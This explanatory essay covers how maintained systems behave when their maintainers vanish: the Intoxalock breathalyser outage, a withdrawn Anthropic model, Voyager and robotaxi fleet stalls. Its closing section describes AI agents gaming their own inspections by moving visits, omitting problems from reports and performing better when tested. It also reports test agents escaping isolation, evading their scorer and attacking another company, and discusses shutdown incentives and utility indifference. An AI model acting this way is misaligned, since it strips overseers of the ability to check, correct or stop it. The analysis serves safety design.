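| Cause | Usual warning | Usual length | Damage to the machine as well? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack on the maintainer | None | Days or weeks | Only if the machine shares its network |
| Strike | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Unlikely |
| Bankruptcy | Little, though customers may hear rumours | Permanent unless somebody buys the business | Unlikely |
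| End of support | Months or years | Permanent | Unlikely |
| Government order | Minutes to days | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Evacuation | Minutes to days | Days to decades | Likely |

Advance warning of a withdrawal helps only if somebody acts on it. If the technicians announce on Monday that they will strike from Friday, the waterworks can have its sensor recalibrated on Thursday and begin the strike with a full 30 days left on its calibration. An evacuation would remove both the technician and the caretaker who tests the water by hand, although most of the people who drink the water would be gone too.

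A short absence of maintainers can become a long one. In August 1981 most of America's air traffic controllers went on strike, and two days later President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. The strike might have lasted a week, but the firings caused a shortage of controllers that lasted for years. Planes kept flying because the Federal Aviation Administration had prepared a fallback plan. Airlines cut about half their peak flights at the busiest airports, and supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike handled the rest.

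### Whether to stop or run on

The basic reason to stop a machine after a long enough absence is that nobody can vouch for it, but a stop also gives the owner a reason to resume maintenance. Suppose each monthly inspection of the waterworks costs 45, as before. If the site kept running normally after a lapse, the owner could skip a year of inspections and save 540 while the town carried the risk. If every lapse put the site on the fixed dose at 5 a day, skipping a month's inspection would save 45 but cost 150. The railway managers before the Waterfall accident were under no such pressure, because their trains ran normally through fifteen years of warnings about the dead man's device.

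The people who depend on the machine are rarely the ones who let the inspection lapse. Shutting the machine down when inspection lapses also gives the maintainer a lot of bargaining power. If finding a new technician takes 20 days and a lapse shuts off the chlorine at a cost of 200 a day, the present technician could demand almost 4,000 just to turn up. Anyone who can disable the maintainer, such as a hacker, could demand as much from every customer. If the machine falls back to the fixed dose instead, the most that anyone could extract from each customer is about 100, plus the cost of switching.

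The fallback should cost enough that the owner would rather pay for inspections, but not so much that anyone could extort the site. With these figures, inspections are worth paying for if the fallback costs more than 1.50 a day. The fixed dose meets both conditions.

The argument about incentives also holds only if the people who suffer from the stop can do something about the lapse, and the drivers stranded by the attack on Intoxalock could not.

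### Eight days without calibration

Consumer Safety Technology, the manufacturer that told NHTSA it opposed emergency overrides on breathalysers, trades as Intoxalock. On 14 March 2026 it suffered a cyberattack and paused some of its systems as a precaution, CT Mirror reported. The breathalysers in customers' cars still worked. But according to Landes's *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S*, the company said the calibration process was connected to the affected system, so drivers who were due for calibration could not get it done.

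According to Intoxalock's log of the outage (2026), the company began letting service centres give each device ten more days on the morning of 18 March. Drivers still had to get their cars to a service centre, so locked cars had to be towed, and the company promised to refund the towing. Calibrations resumed at 5:30 pm Eastern time on 22 March, eight days after the attack.

Some drivers couldn't get the extension. Landes lists Arkansas, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington as excluded, but Intoxalock lists only Michigan and Washington on its own page. Intoxalock gave Tennessee drivers until 24 March.

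#### How many drivers the outage caught

Reports of the attack often mentioned 150,000 people, which is roughly how many use Intoxalock's devices in a year. Most of them never reached a calibration deadline during the outage. The best figure for those who did covers only Connecticut. Intoxalock told reporters on 21 March that it had about 6,000 customers there, and that 7–10% of them (420 to 600 people) would have needed a calibration since the attack.

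The company's estimate is surprisingly low. Connecticut drivers calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If they all waited until day 30 and their deadlines were evenly spread, 8/30 of them, or 27%, would reach their deadline during an eight-day outage. By day seven, when the company gave its estimate, 23% would already have reached it.

One possible explanation is that many drivers get their devices calibrated early. If everybody went on day 25, no device would have been more than 25 days past its last calibration when the attack came. Only the 8% (2/25) at 23 days or more would have reached day 30 within the week. The company may also have underestimated because it was facing angry customers. If early visits are the explanation, Connecticut's five-day window for calibrating was unintentionally protecting drivers.

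Nationally, 7–10% of 150,000 drivers would be 10,500 to 15,000, and 27% would be about 40,000. Both estimates are probably too high, because a year's customers don't all have a device at the same time, and Intoxalock says some states require calibration only every 120 days. Kauffman (2026), in *Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks*, reports that lawyers suing the company put the number in the "tens of thousands".

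Suppose an outage lasts D days, calibrations are due every T days, and devices allow a grace period of g days. About (D − g)/T of users will run out of grace period before the outage ends, or none if g is at least D.

| Days between calibrations | Grace period | Share locked out by an eight-day outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | None | 27% |
| 30 | 5 days | 10% |
| 30 | 10 days | None |
| 60 | None | 13% |
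| 60 | 7 days | 1.7% |
| 180 | 7 days | 0.6% |

A ten-day grace period built into every device would have covered the whole outage. Even if the service centres had then worked through the queue in order at their usual pace, everyone would have been eight days late, which is within the ten. Intoxalock did grant the same ten days, but four days into the outage and only to people who could reach a service centre. However, drivers who get used to visiting the service centre on the last day of a built-in grace period have none left when an outage begins.

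#### What state rules already allowed

The sensors almost certainly didn't require a lockout on day 30. When NHTSA revised its specifications, a coalition of manufacturers told it that most devices could go two or three months between checks, and the agency added optional tests of whether a device stays calibrated for up to 187 days. But states also use the visits to supervise drivers, since the technician downloads the record of breath tests and looks for tampering. NHTSA therefore treated the time between visits separately from how long a sensor stays accurate, and let states decide how often visits should happen.

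Many devices use one lock to enforce both sensor checks and supervision. A better design would have two deadlines, a long one for the sensor and a shorter one for supervision. Missing the shorter one could prompt the authorities to call and ask what happened, rather than stop the car from starting.

Some state rules allowed extra time after a missed service, but most of that time depended on the manufacturer. The Alabama Department of Forensic Sciences' *Ignition Interlock Operating Parameters for Alabama* sets a 25-day service period and a five-day countdown. The device then locks, but a PIN can reset it until day 65. That would have covered an outage four times as long, if someone could still issue the PINs.

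Under the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Device Routine Maintenance and Calibration*, only the manufacturer or its representative can override a lockout remotely, for 12 hours at a time. A driver would have needed 16 overrides to get through eight days. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 204-50-092* also leaves the decision to the manufacturer, and a proposed version in the Washington State Register's *WSR 19-24-071* limits each override to four hours. Drivers in both states must still pass their breath tests. These overrides give a driver enough time to reach a service centre, but they are little help if the centre can't calibrate devices.

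Under the stricter rule in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, *540 CMR 25.00*, one missed visit starts a 48-hour countdown, after which only the service provider can unlock the car. The driver can ask for a hearing, and the state can excuse the lockout, but the provider must still unlock the car. Maine's *Standards and specifications for ignition interlock devices* give the driver a five-day warning before a permanent lockout.

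Iowa, where Intoxalock is based, had the most useful provisions. The Iowa Administrative Code's *IID maintenance and reports* permits up to 180 days between calibrations for fuel-cell devices that pass extra tests, and lets a technician replace an overdue device with a calibrated one. Calibrated spares would have helped a great deal if technicians could fit them without the same computer system, but Intoxalock had paused installations too.

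Drivers couldn't always switch companies either. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Calibration and monitoring visit* requires providers to repair or replace a faulty device within 48 hours, but bars drivers who owe one provider money from having another install a device.

The drivers also risked official penalties. Connecticut adds 30 days on an interlock for anyone who doesn't appear within five days of a scheduled service, according to Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2022). In Oklahoma, the Board of Tests for Alcohol and Drug Influence told drivers to contact the company and keep records of their attempts, and said it would decide later whether they had complied (*Notice to IDAP Participants Regarding Intoxalock Ignition Interlock Service Disruption*, 2026). In September the board proposed several rule changes, including one that would count 90 days in permanent lockout as failing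 the programme. None of the purposes in its *Rule Impact Statement* concerns an outage at a provider.

One driver, Derrick Curry, alleges that his car shut off on a city street, that he paid more than $700 for a tow, and that he lost his job two days later. An engine that cuts out on the road would be a different and more dangerous fault than a lockout. Intoxalock hasn't yet filed a formal answer, and Kauffman reports that a judge has paused the case until February 2027 while the company finishes its investigation.

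#### A deadline on a sticker

Massachusetts had already been through a similar attack with far less trouble. On 30 March 2021, Applus Technologies shut down the state's car inspection system, which it ran, because of malware. The state normally did about 15,000 inspections a day. According to WBUR's *RMV Extends Inspection Sticker Grace Period Until End Of May* (2021), Applus expected the system to be back after two and a half weeks. By then the backlog must have been well over 200,000 cars. The state extended the deadline to the end of April, then to the end of May.

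The deadline was printed on a windscreen sticker and the police enforced it, so cars still started after it passed. Officials could move it for everyone with an announcement. They also said they would hold Applus accountable, which put pressure on the one party that could restore the inspections. A paper deadline is easier to ignore than an automatic lock, and a convicted drunk driver has more reason than most people to ignore one. But an automatic lock can be just as flexible if someone other than the maintainer can extend its deadline.

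### An AI model withdrawn in an evening

The Intoxalock drivers had working machines but no inspections, whereas businesses that build on an AI supplier's model can lose the model even when all their own tests are up to date.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez explains that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. He cites an Axios report that it had 90 minutes to do so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, which it understood to be a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

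Programs that called Fable 5 soon got 404 ("not found") errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. The model had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have built much on it, and the damage was probably small. The same order would have broken far more if the model had been in use for a year.

A grace period can't help with this kind of withdrawal, because the model is no longer available to run. An agent in the middle of a task stops getting replies, so the cleanup program has to work without the model. That program should also recognise a withdrawal, because software that retries after every error could keep calling a missing model for 19 days, leaving the task half finished.

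If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans, which would have reduced the disruption. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that AI developers and their customers must now consider whether they need such checks. Sudden withdrawals may also become more common. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills introduced in Congress between July and September. One would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage.

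#### Substitute models

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and devtake advised moving to Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. This is sensible for a chatbot that recommends films, but in an agent that can issue refunds or set a chlorine dose, it replaces a model that passed the agent's tests with one that hasn't been through the same tests. The service keeps running, but the operator has no better evidence for trusting it than if the original agent's tests had expired. The substitute should therefore have no more powers than an agent whose tests are overdue.

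The operator may also not notice the switch. Some software automatically sends requests to another model when the first doesn't answer. devtake warned against this because of unexpected bills, but the safety problem is more serious, since the operator's records could show uninterrupted service with a valid inspection. Perez notes that Fable 5's own safeguards diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A waterworks agent asking about chlorine might have relied on two models from its first day, so its operator would have had to test both.

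The operator can choose a substitute model and test it before anyone needs it, running the same test cases on both models and repeating them whenever the instructions or tools change. If the substitute passes the tests for searching records but fails those for refunds, it gets permission only to search. It also helps to use the substitute for a day now and then, with someone watching, because instructions refined for one model often work less well with another.

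All this roughly doubles the cost of testing, which seems worthwhile for an agent whose absence would hurt people but excessive for one that sorts email.

The best substitute depends on which kind of withdrawal the operator is worried about. A second model from the same supplier would have stayed available after the order of 12 June, but might not if the supplier went bankrupt. A model from another company protects against both. No supplier can switch off a model stored on the operator's own computers, but a government could still forbid its use, and the operator would have to find and fix its faults alone.

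### Machines that carry on alone

Spacecraft engineers usually do the opposite when a maintainer is absent. When the command timer runs out, the spacecraft changes mode but continues its mission.

In April 1978, the timer on Voyager 2 ran out because, by NASA's account, the team was busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and hadn't sent a command for a week. The spacecraft switched from its working receiver to the backup, which was faulty. It then switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. A week later the timer selected the backup again, and engineers learned to reach it by carefully tuning their signal. The timer saved the mission, but a missed routine message had triggered the first switch, and nobody knows how long the main receiver would otherwise have lasted.

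NASA then had a spacecraft with one damaged receiver and no way to repair it. The agency stored a program on board called the Backup Mission Load. If commands permanently stop arriving, the program will keep pointing the antenna at Earth, collecting data from the instruments and sending back the results for as long as the spacecraft works.

Voyager 2 has since spent long periods without guidance. The only antenna on Earth that can send it commands, in Australia, was under repair from March 2020 to February 2021, and NASA sent the spacecraft little more than a test message in that time. In July 2023 a mistaken command turned the spacecraft's antenna two degrees away from Earth. Voyager 2 is programmed to correct its antenna's direction several times a year, so contact would probably have returned by itself in October, but NASA restored it in August by sending a stronger signal.

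Voyager should clearly keep running when it loses contact, because a faulty Voyager can't hurt anybody and a stopped one is useless. A faulty chlorine pump can hurt people, and stopping it doesn't make it useless. NASA's method is still useful for AI agents, though. NASA wrote and checked the instructions for working alone while it could still talk to the spacecraft, limited them to a few tasks that need no new decisions, and included a regular attempt to restore contact.

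#### Products whose makers have gone

When companies go bankrupt or end support, they leave many ordinary products in Voyager's position, usually without having prepared them for it. Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had the implant and could no longer count on repairs.

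The implants kept working until something broke. If each had been designed to stop when maintenance lapsed, hundreds of people would have lost their artificial vision to protect them from a risk that was mostly to themselves. Most would surely have preferred to choose. This exception to the case for stopping is fairly general. If the person at risk is the user, understands the risk and wants to continue, the user should probably decide whether the system stops.

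Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children, relied on language models running on remote computers. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024, the company warned parents that the robot would stop working. It later released an update that let owners connect the robot to software on their own computers. This kept a much-loved toy working, but it also made parents responsible for an AI system that talks to their children, and few of them would know how to test one.

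### When the missing maintainer is an AI agent

The waterworks' agent monitors the dosing pump and reports faults, so the pump loses its inspector if the agent stops working. An agent can become unavailable for most of the same reasons as a technician, but also because its operator reaches a spending limit, a credential expires, or a supplier adds a safeguard that blocks questions about chemicals.

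A technician who is out with flu might miss ten sites. If agents built on the same model inspect 500 waterworks, withdrawing that model stops inspections at all 500 at once, and no company keeps enough technicians to visit them all that week.

Frequent inspection can make this worse if each check is valid for only a short time. If an agent checks every pump hourly and each check is valid for two hours, every pump will lapse within two hours of the withdrawal, before anyone can drive to the first site. It is better to trigger the alarm and the stop separately. Two missed checks can alert a person, while each check stays valid for as long as a person needs to get there, perhaps seven days. If the pump develops hidden faults at the same rate as the chlorine sensor, waiting seven days adds only about 0.7% to the chance of one.

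Agents that inspect each other can become stuck. Suppose agent A runs the tests for agent B, and B runs the tests for A. If A's model is unavailable for three weeks, B's tests expire and B loses its permission to act. When A returns, its own tests are overdue, and only B can run them. Neither can restart the other without breaking the rules. The operator can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each inspector to whatever it inspects. Every loop needs at least one outside inspector, and at least one of those should be a person.

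An inspecting agent can also appear to be present after a substitute model has taken over, because the reports keep arriving in the same format. The substitute may miss more faults, so each report should record which model wrote it, and the pump's controller should accept the report only if that model has passed the tests for inspecting pumps.

### Arrangements to make in advance

A second maintainer is the obvious protection. If two technicians are each unavailable for eight days a year, and their absences are independent, both will be away at once for only about four hours a year. If they work for the same company, the overlap could be close to the full eight days. The second maintainer must also be able to do the job. Illinois had seven approved breathalyser vendors when NHTSA was revising its specifications, but having several vendors doesn't help if each can calibrate only its own devices.

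Many inspections could take place locally. Under Oregon's rules, an ignition interlock needs no adjustment if its reading of a reference gas is within 0.005 of the correct value. That check takes a few minutes and requires a gas cylinder, which can last up to three years. The rules also require the technician to upload the device's records to the manufacturer during the calibration. If the device could store the result and send it later, an attack on the manufacturer would delay the upload but wouldn't stop anyone from using their car.

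The equivalent for an AI agent is for the operator to keep the test cases, the approved answers and the program that checks the agent's answers against them on its own computers. The agent must not be able to read the approved answers. The operator could then retest the agent even if the company that designed the tests closed.

Staggered deadlines limit how much a single absence can affect. If the waterworks had three chlorine sensors all due on the same day each month, an eight-day absence would have a 27% chance of putting all three out of date. If they were due ten days apart, the same absence would have an 80% chance of putting one out of date but would never affect two, and the other two could keep supplying the agent with readings. This schedule would require three visits a month instead of one.

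Inspecting early has a similar effect with a single sensor. If a technician comes every 20 days instead of every 30 and the validity period stays at 30, the site always has at least ten days of validity left. This takes 50% more visits, but it also cuts the average chance of a hidden fault from 1.5% to 1%. Keeping the 30-day visits and extending the validity period to 40 days would give the same margin without extra visits, but it would raise the chance of a fault during every long absence.

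An owner can ask a maintainer to place any special tools in *escrow*, where a third party holds the software, keys and manuals and releases them if the maintainer fails. The contract should define failure by something anyone can check, such as 72 hours without a calibration service, because a company in trouble will usually insist that it is about to recover. A state could have held codes that extend the calibration deadline on Intoxalock's devices by ten days. Someone also has to test the tools periodically, since software that nobody has installed for five years may no longer run. Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the keys, so the codes should do as little as possible. A code that extends a deadline once is much less dangerous than one that switches off the breath test.

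An AI supplier is unlikely to put its best model in escrow for a water company, because the model is too valuable. The water company can more realistically ask for notice of withdrawals, access to model versions that do not change, and a copy of its own agent's instructions, records and settings in a form that another model can use.

If everything else fails, people have to run the equipment themselves. The waterworks needs a pump that can be set by hand and a printed page with the last trusted dose, the limits for adjusting it and the telephone number of somebody who can answer questions. The caretaker should practise setting the dose by hand once or twice a year, with the agent switched off and the technician watching. The first attempt will probably reveal a problem nobody had thought of, such as the technician having the only key to the pump room.

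## When the supervisors of a whole fleet are overloaded or cut off

A caretaker who has practised setting the dose by hand can take over one chlorine pump, but an operator with a thousand machines usually relies on a small team of remote supervisors. A machine that can't determine what to do stops and requests help from one of them. This works while few machines need help at once. But machines in a fleet run the same software and often run into the same problem at the same time, so their requests can bunch up, as lost heartbeats do when a cable fails or as lockouts did among Intoxalock's customers.

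A stop that is safe for one machine can also be dangerous when hundreds stop at once. Drivers can steer around one stalled taxi, but dozens stalled on the main roads hold up ambulances and the staff coming to move the taxis. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) did this in two cities within four months.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the city's main robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

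Sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their normal level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

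Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had initially refused to give the figures, citing trade secrets.

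The city's emergency services had a worse evening than Waymo's account suggests. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on their behalf, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the overload that delayed help for the cars also delayed the people who most needed them moved.

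### How a backlog grows

Suppose ten supervisors look after 1,000 cars and take one minute to answer each request, so together they can answer 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the cars send 100 requests an hour. The supervisors are then busy about 17% of the time, and almost every car gets an immediate answer.

Then a blackout raises the rate to 2,000 requests an hour, or two for each car. The supervisors still answer 600, so the backlog starts growing by 1,400 an hour. It can't keep growing that fast, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If B cars are waiting, the rest send 2(1,000 − B) requests an hour, and the backlog grows by

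2(1,000 − B) − 600 = 1,400 − 2B

an hour. It passes 100 cars in under five minutes and 400 within half an hour, then levels off at 700. By then only 300 cars are moving, and a car that asks for help waits 70 minutes.

| Supervisors | Cars waiting once the backlog levels off | Time to get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 40 | About 30 | About a minute |

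Forty supervisors could keep up, but on an ordinary day they would be idle 96% of the time. It would be much cheaper to have each car send requests a quarter as often, which the original ten supervisors could handle.

The backlog also continues after the lights come back on. If 700 cars were waiting at that point and requests fell to their usual rate, the supervisors would need about another 80 minutes to clear the queue. In San Francisco, reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A slow-clearing queue would explain this late peak, but so might the traffic jams.

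Waymo has more supervisors per car than this example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. At one minute per request, 70 people could answer 4,200 requests an hour. Before the service stopped, the cars in San Francisco crossed dark signals at an average of perhaps 1,200 an hour. The assistants could have confirmed every crossing at that rate, so something else must have gone wrong. The requests may have come in a sharp peak or taken much longer than a minute each, or fewer assistants may have been available that Saturday.

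Another possibility is that the software assigned the requests badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, though he made clear he was speculating. He had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thought they could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

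Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies he asked, including Waymo, refused to say.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This is especially good because one decision by a person replaces thousands of separate confirmations. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a hearing in March and said it had also given its hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency.

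These changes should help in another blackout, but critics were more worried about an earthquake. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle one properly. An earthquake could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and an alert at headquarters wouldn't help a car that can't receive messages. San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. Waymo replied to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address.

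California's regulators said they would look into the blackout, but neither the CPUC nor the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) appears to have published a finding on its cause. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that when local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and report immobilised cars, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet.

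The CPUC has been more relaxed. In August it let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In September it proposed rule changes on permits, exemptions and airports (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*).

In the meantime, Waymo's cars had jammed part of the city again on 4 July, when heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of them. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A car waiting in a queue uses up its battery, just as the parked train at Lac-Mégantic was losing air pressure in its brakes. The mayor then wrote to the state asking for proof that fleets can handle large incidents. His letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks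 tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), said that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed.

### Wuhan, where the cars may have lost contact

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that over a hundred cars froze, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries, although other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

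FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account. The car's screen displayed a message to stay inside with the seatbelt on, and that staff should arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an operator, who blamed a network fault and suggested getting out. The doors still opened, so the passenger walked away, which would have been a harder choice on an elevated highway at night.

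Neither Baidu nor the authorities had published a specific cause by early September, although city officials had promised to publish their findings. The police initially said only that they suspected a system failure. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and a built-in rule then made them stop where they were. This fits what the operator told the passenger, though it isn't an official finding. But Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, and a complete loss of contact with the cloud would presumably have stopped more than about a tenth of them, unless most were already parked.

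Waymo's assistants in San Francisco were answering, but too slowly, so more staff or fewer requests would have helped. If the commentary is right, the cars in Wuhan had lost their connection and needed a different remedy, because extra staff could not have helped them.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and a few weeks later China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that authorisations had resumed. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. The most useful response may be a mandatory national standard, drafted by June and awaiting approval. It would require a car to rely on its own systems when communications are poor or remote help fails.

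### Designing a stop for the whole fleet

The simplest way to protect supervisors is to let the machine decide alone in situations it handles well. Asking a person takes longer when the queue is long. A five-second confirmation is worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a mistake, but a 70-minute one leaves a car standing in a junction. The person may also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

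Letting the cars lower their standards whenever the supervisors are busy would be dangerous, because they would then take the most risks in the strangest conditions. The operator should use the record from ordinary days to decide in advance which situations no longer need a supervisor's confirmation, and apply the same list however busy the supervisors are. In any other situation, a car can often take another route instead of asking.

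Limiting requests also means limiting the number of cars that might send them. In the queue example, 100 cars are waiting within five minutes, and nearly 600 would be waiting after 55 minutes, which is about how long Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge began. Software should therefore stop new trips when the backlog passes a set size, and a person should decide when to resume them.

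A car that has to stop should stop at the kerb, not in the lane. When a driverless car can't continue, it enters a state the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may belong in a lower category of automation. Several companies told Markey that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, but Markey's report points out that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without help. A car should therefore ask for help before it enters a junction, while it still has somewhere to pull over, and on an elevated road it should try to reach the next exit.

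Kerb space can run out too. At six metres each, 700 parked cars would fill more than four kilometres. Someone has to decide which cars go where, keep the routes to hospitals and fire stations clear, and send the cars back to their depots in waves, as Waymo eventually did. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the operator may have had to free certain cars first. Software that handles each car separately may not find the right order.

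When the network fails, central coordination fails too. So does California's two-minute rule, because a car with no signal can't receive the order to leave. Each car therefore needs stored instructions, which could include several parking places, listed in a different order for each car so that hundreds don't all head for the same one.

The operator then has to test the fleet with supervision cut off everywhere at once. Cutting off one car at a time would show that each can stop safely, but not how many streets the stopped cars would block together. Disconnecting a thousand cars in a live city would be irresponsible, but the operator can simulate the full fleet and check the simulation against a few dozen real cars on a closed site. The main measure should be the number of lanes still blocked an hour later. The test should also cut power to the supervisors' building. Waymo began recalling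 some cars at about 3 pm on the day of the blackout because its own facilities had lost power.

### Software agents waiting for approval

Many software agents also stop and wait for a person, usually before a risky action such as a refund. If a courier's computers fail and 1,000 customer-service agents all ask to refund late parcels, the queue behaves much like the one for the cars. A waiting agent may have locked a customer's account or reserved the last item in stock, and the approval system should put requests from such agents first. It should also allow each agent only one open request, since resending unanswered requests makes the queue longer.

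An approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. If somebody takes 70 minutes to approve a purchase, the price may have changed, so the agent should check the conditions again before it buys.

An overloaded approver may also start clicking "yes" without reading. This is probably more dangerous for software agents than for robotaxis, because a car can reject bad advice about the road in front of it, while an agent normally goes ahead once its request is approved. Unanswered requests should therefore be refused automatically when they time out.

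When many requests have the same cause, one person can answer them together, as Waymo does when it marks a region as blacked out. For example, a manager could approve refunds for every parcel delayed that day, up to a fixed amount each. One careless decision would then affect a thousand customers, so the approval needs a limit on the total refunded and a second person to check it.

Software fleets can also grow much faster than fleets of cars. A company can start another 1,000 agents in minutes, but training another ten approvers takes much longer. The company should limit the number of agents to what its approvers can handle on a bad day.

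The waterworks could have the same problem if its owner ran 500 similar sites. A storm could push the river water outside the tested range at all of them in one afternoon. Each site would switch to its simple controller without waiting for a human response. But the caretakers might all ring the same number, printed on the page beside the pump, so that page should also tell them what to do if nobody answers.

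## Agents that can influence their own stop

Unlike a valve, an AI agent can often influence its own inspection. Suppose the waterworks' agent also keeps the technician's calendar, writes the monthly report, and emails the company that renews its permission. It can then influence whether the inspection happens by moving the visit, change what the inspection finds by working more carefully that day, and affect whether the company renews its permission by leaving problems out of the report. An agent could do any of this without planning to escape control. For example, an agent instructed to keep costs down might postpone a visit that costs 45 simply because the sensor passed last month.

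Agents have already interfered with their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, reached the open internet, and tried to evade the program that was scoring them. About 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

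### Reasons to avoid a stop or seek one

Whether an agent has a reason to interfere depends on how it values the two outcomes. "Value" here only describes which outcomes the agent's choices favour, and implies nothing about feelings. If running on is worth V to the agent, a stop is worth S, and the chance of renewal is r, the agent can expect

rV + (1 − r)S

Suppose an agent expects a score of V if its inspection is renewed and S if the inspection lapses and the agent is stopped. Each percentage point the agent adds to r, the probability of renewal, raises its expected score by (V − S)/100. If V is larger than S, the agent has a reason to secure renewal. This is true of an agent that earns a point for every finished job, because it finishes nothing while stopped. If S is larger, the agent has a reason to let the inspection lapse, as might an agent that loses a point for every mistake but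 nothing for being idle. Even a tiny difference can matter, because moving a calendar entry takes an agent almost no effort.

One remedy, called *utility indifference*, is to make V and S equal by giving the agent a compensating reward whenever somebody stops it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the stop equipment working, to make sure the people who give the order are well informed, or to avoid starting sub-agents that won't stop. A later version deals with the equipment and the sub-agents but still gives the agent no reason to keep those people informed, which is a serious gap if they rely on the agent's reports.

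### Learning from interruptions

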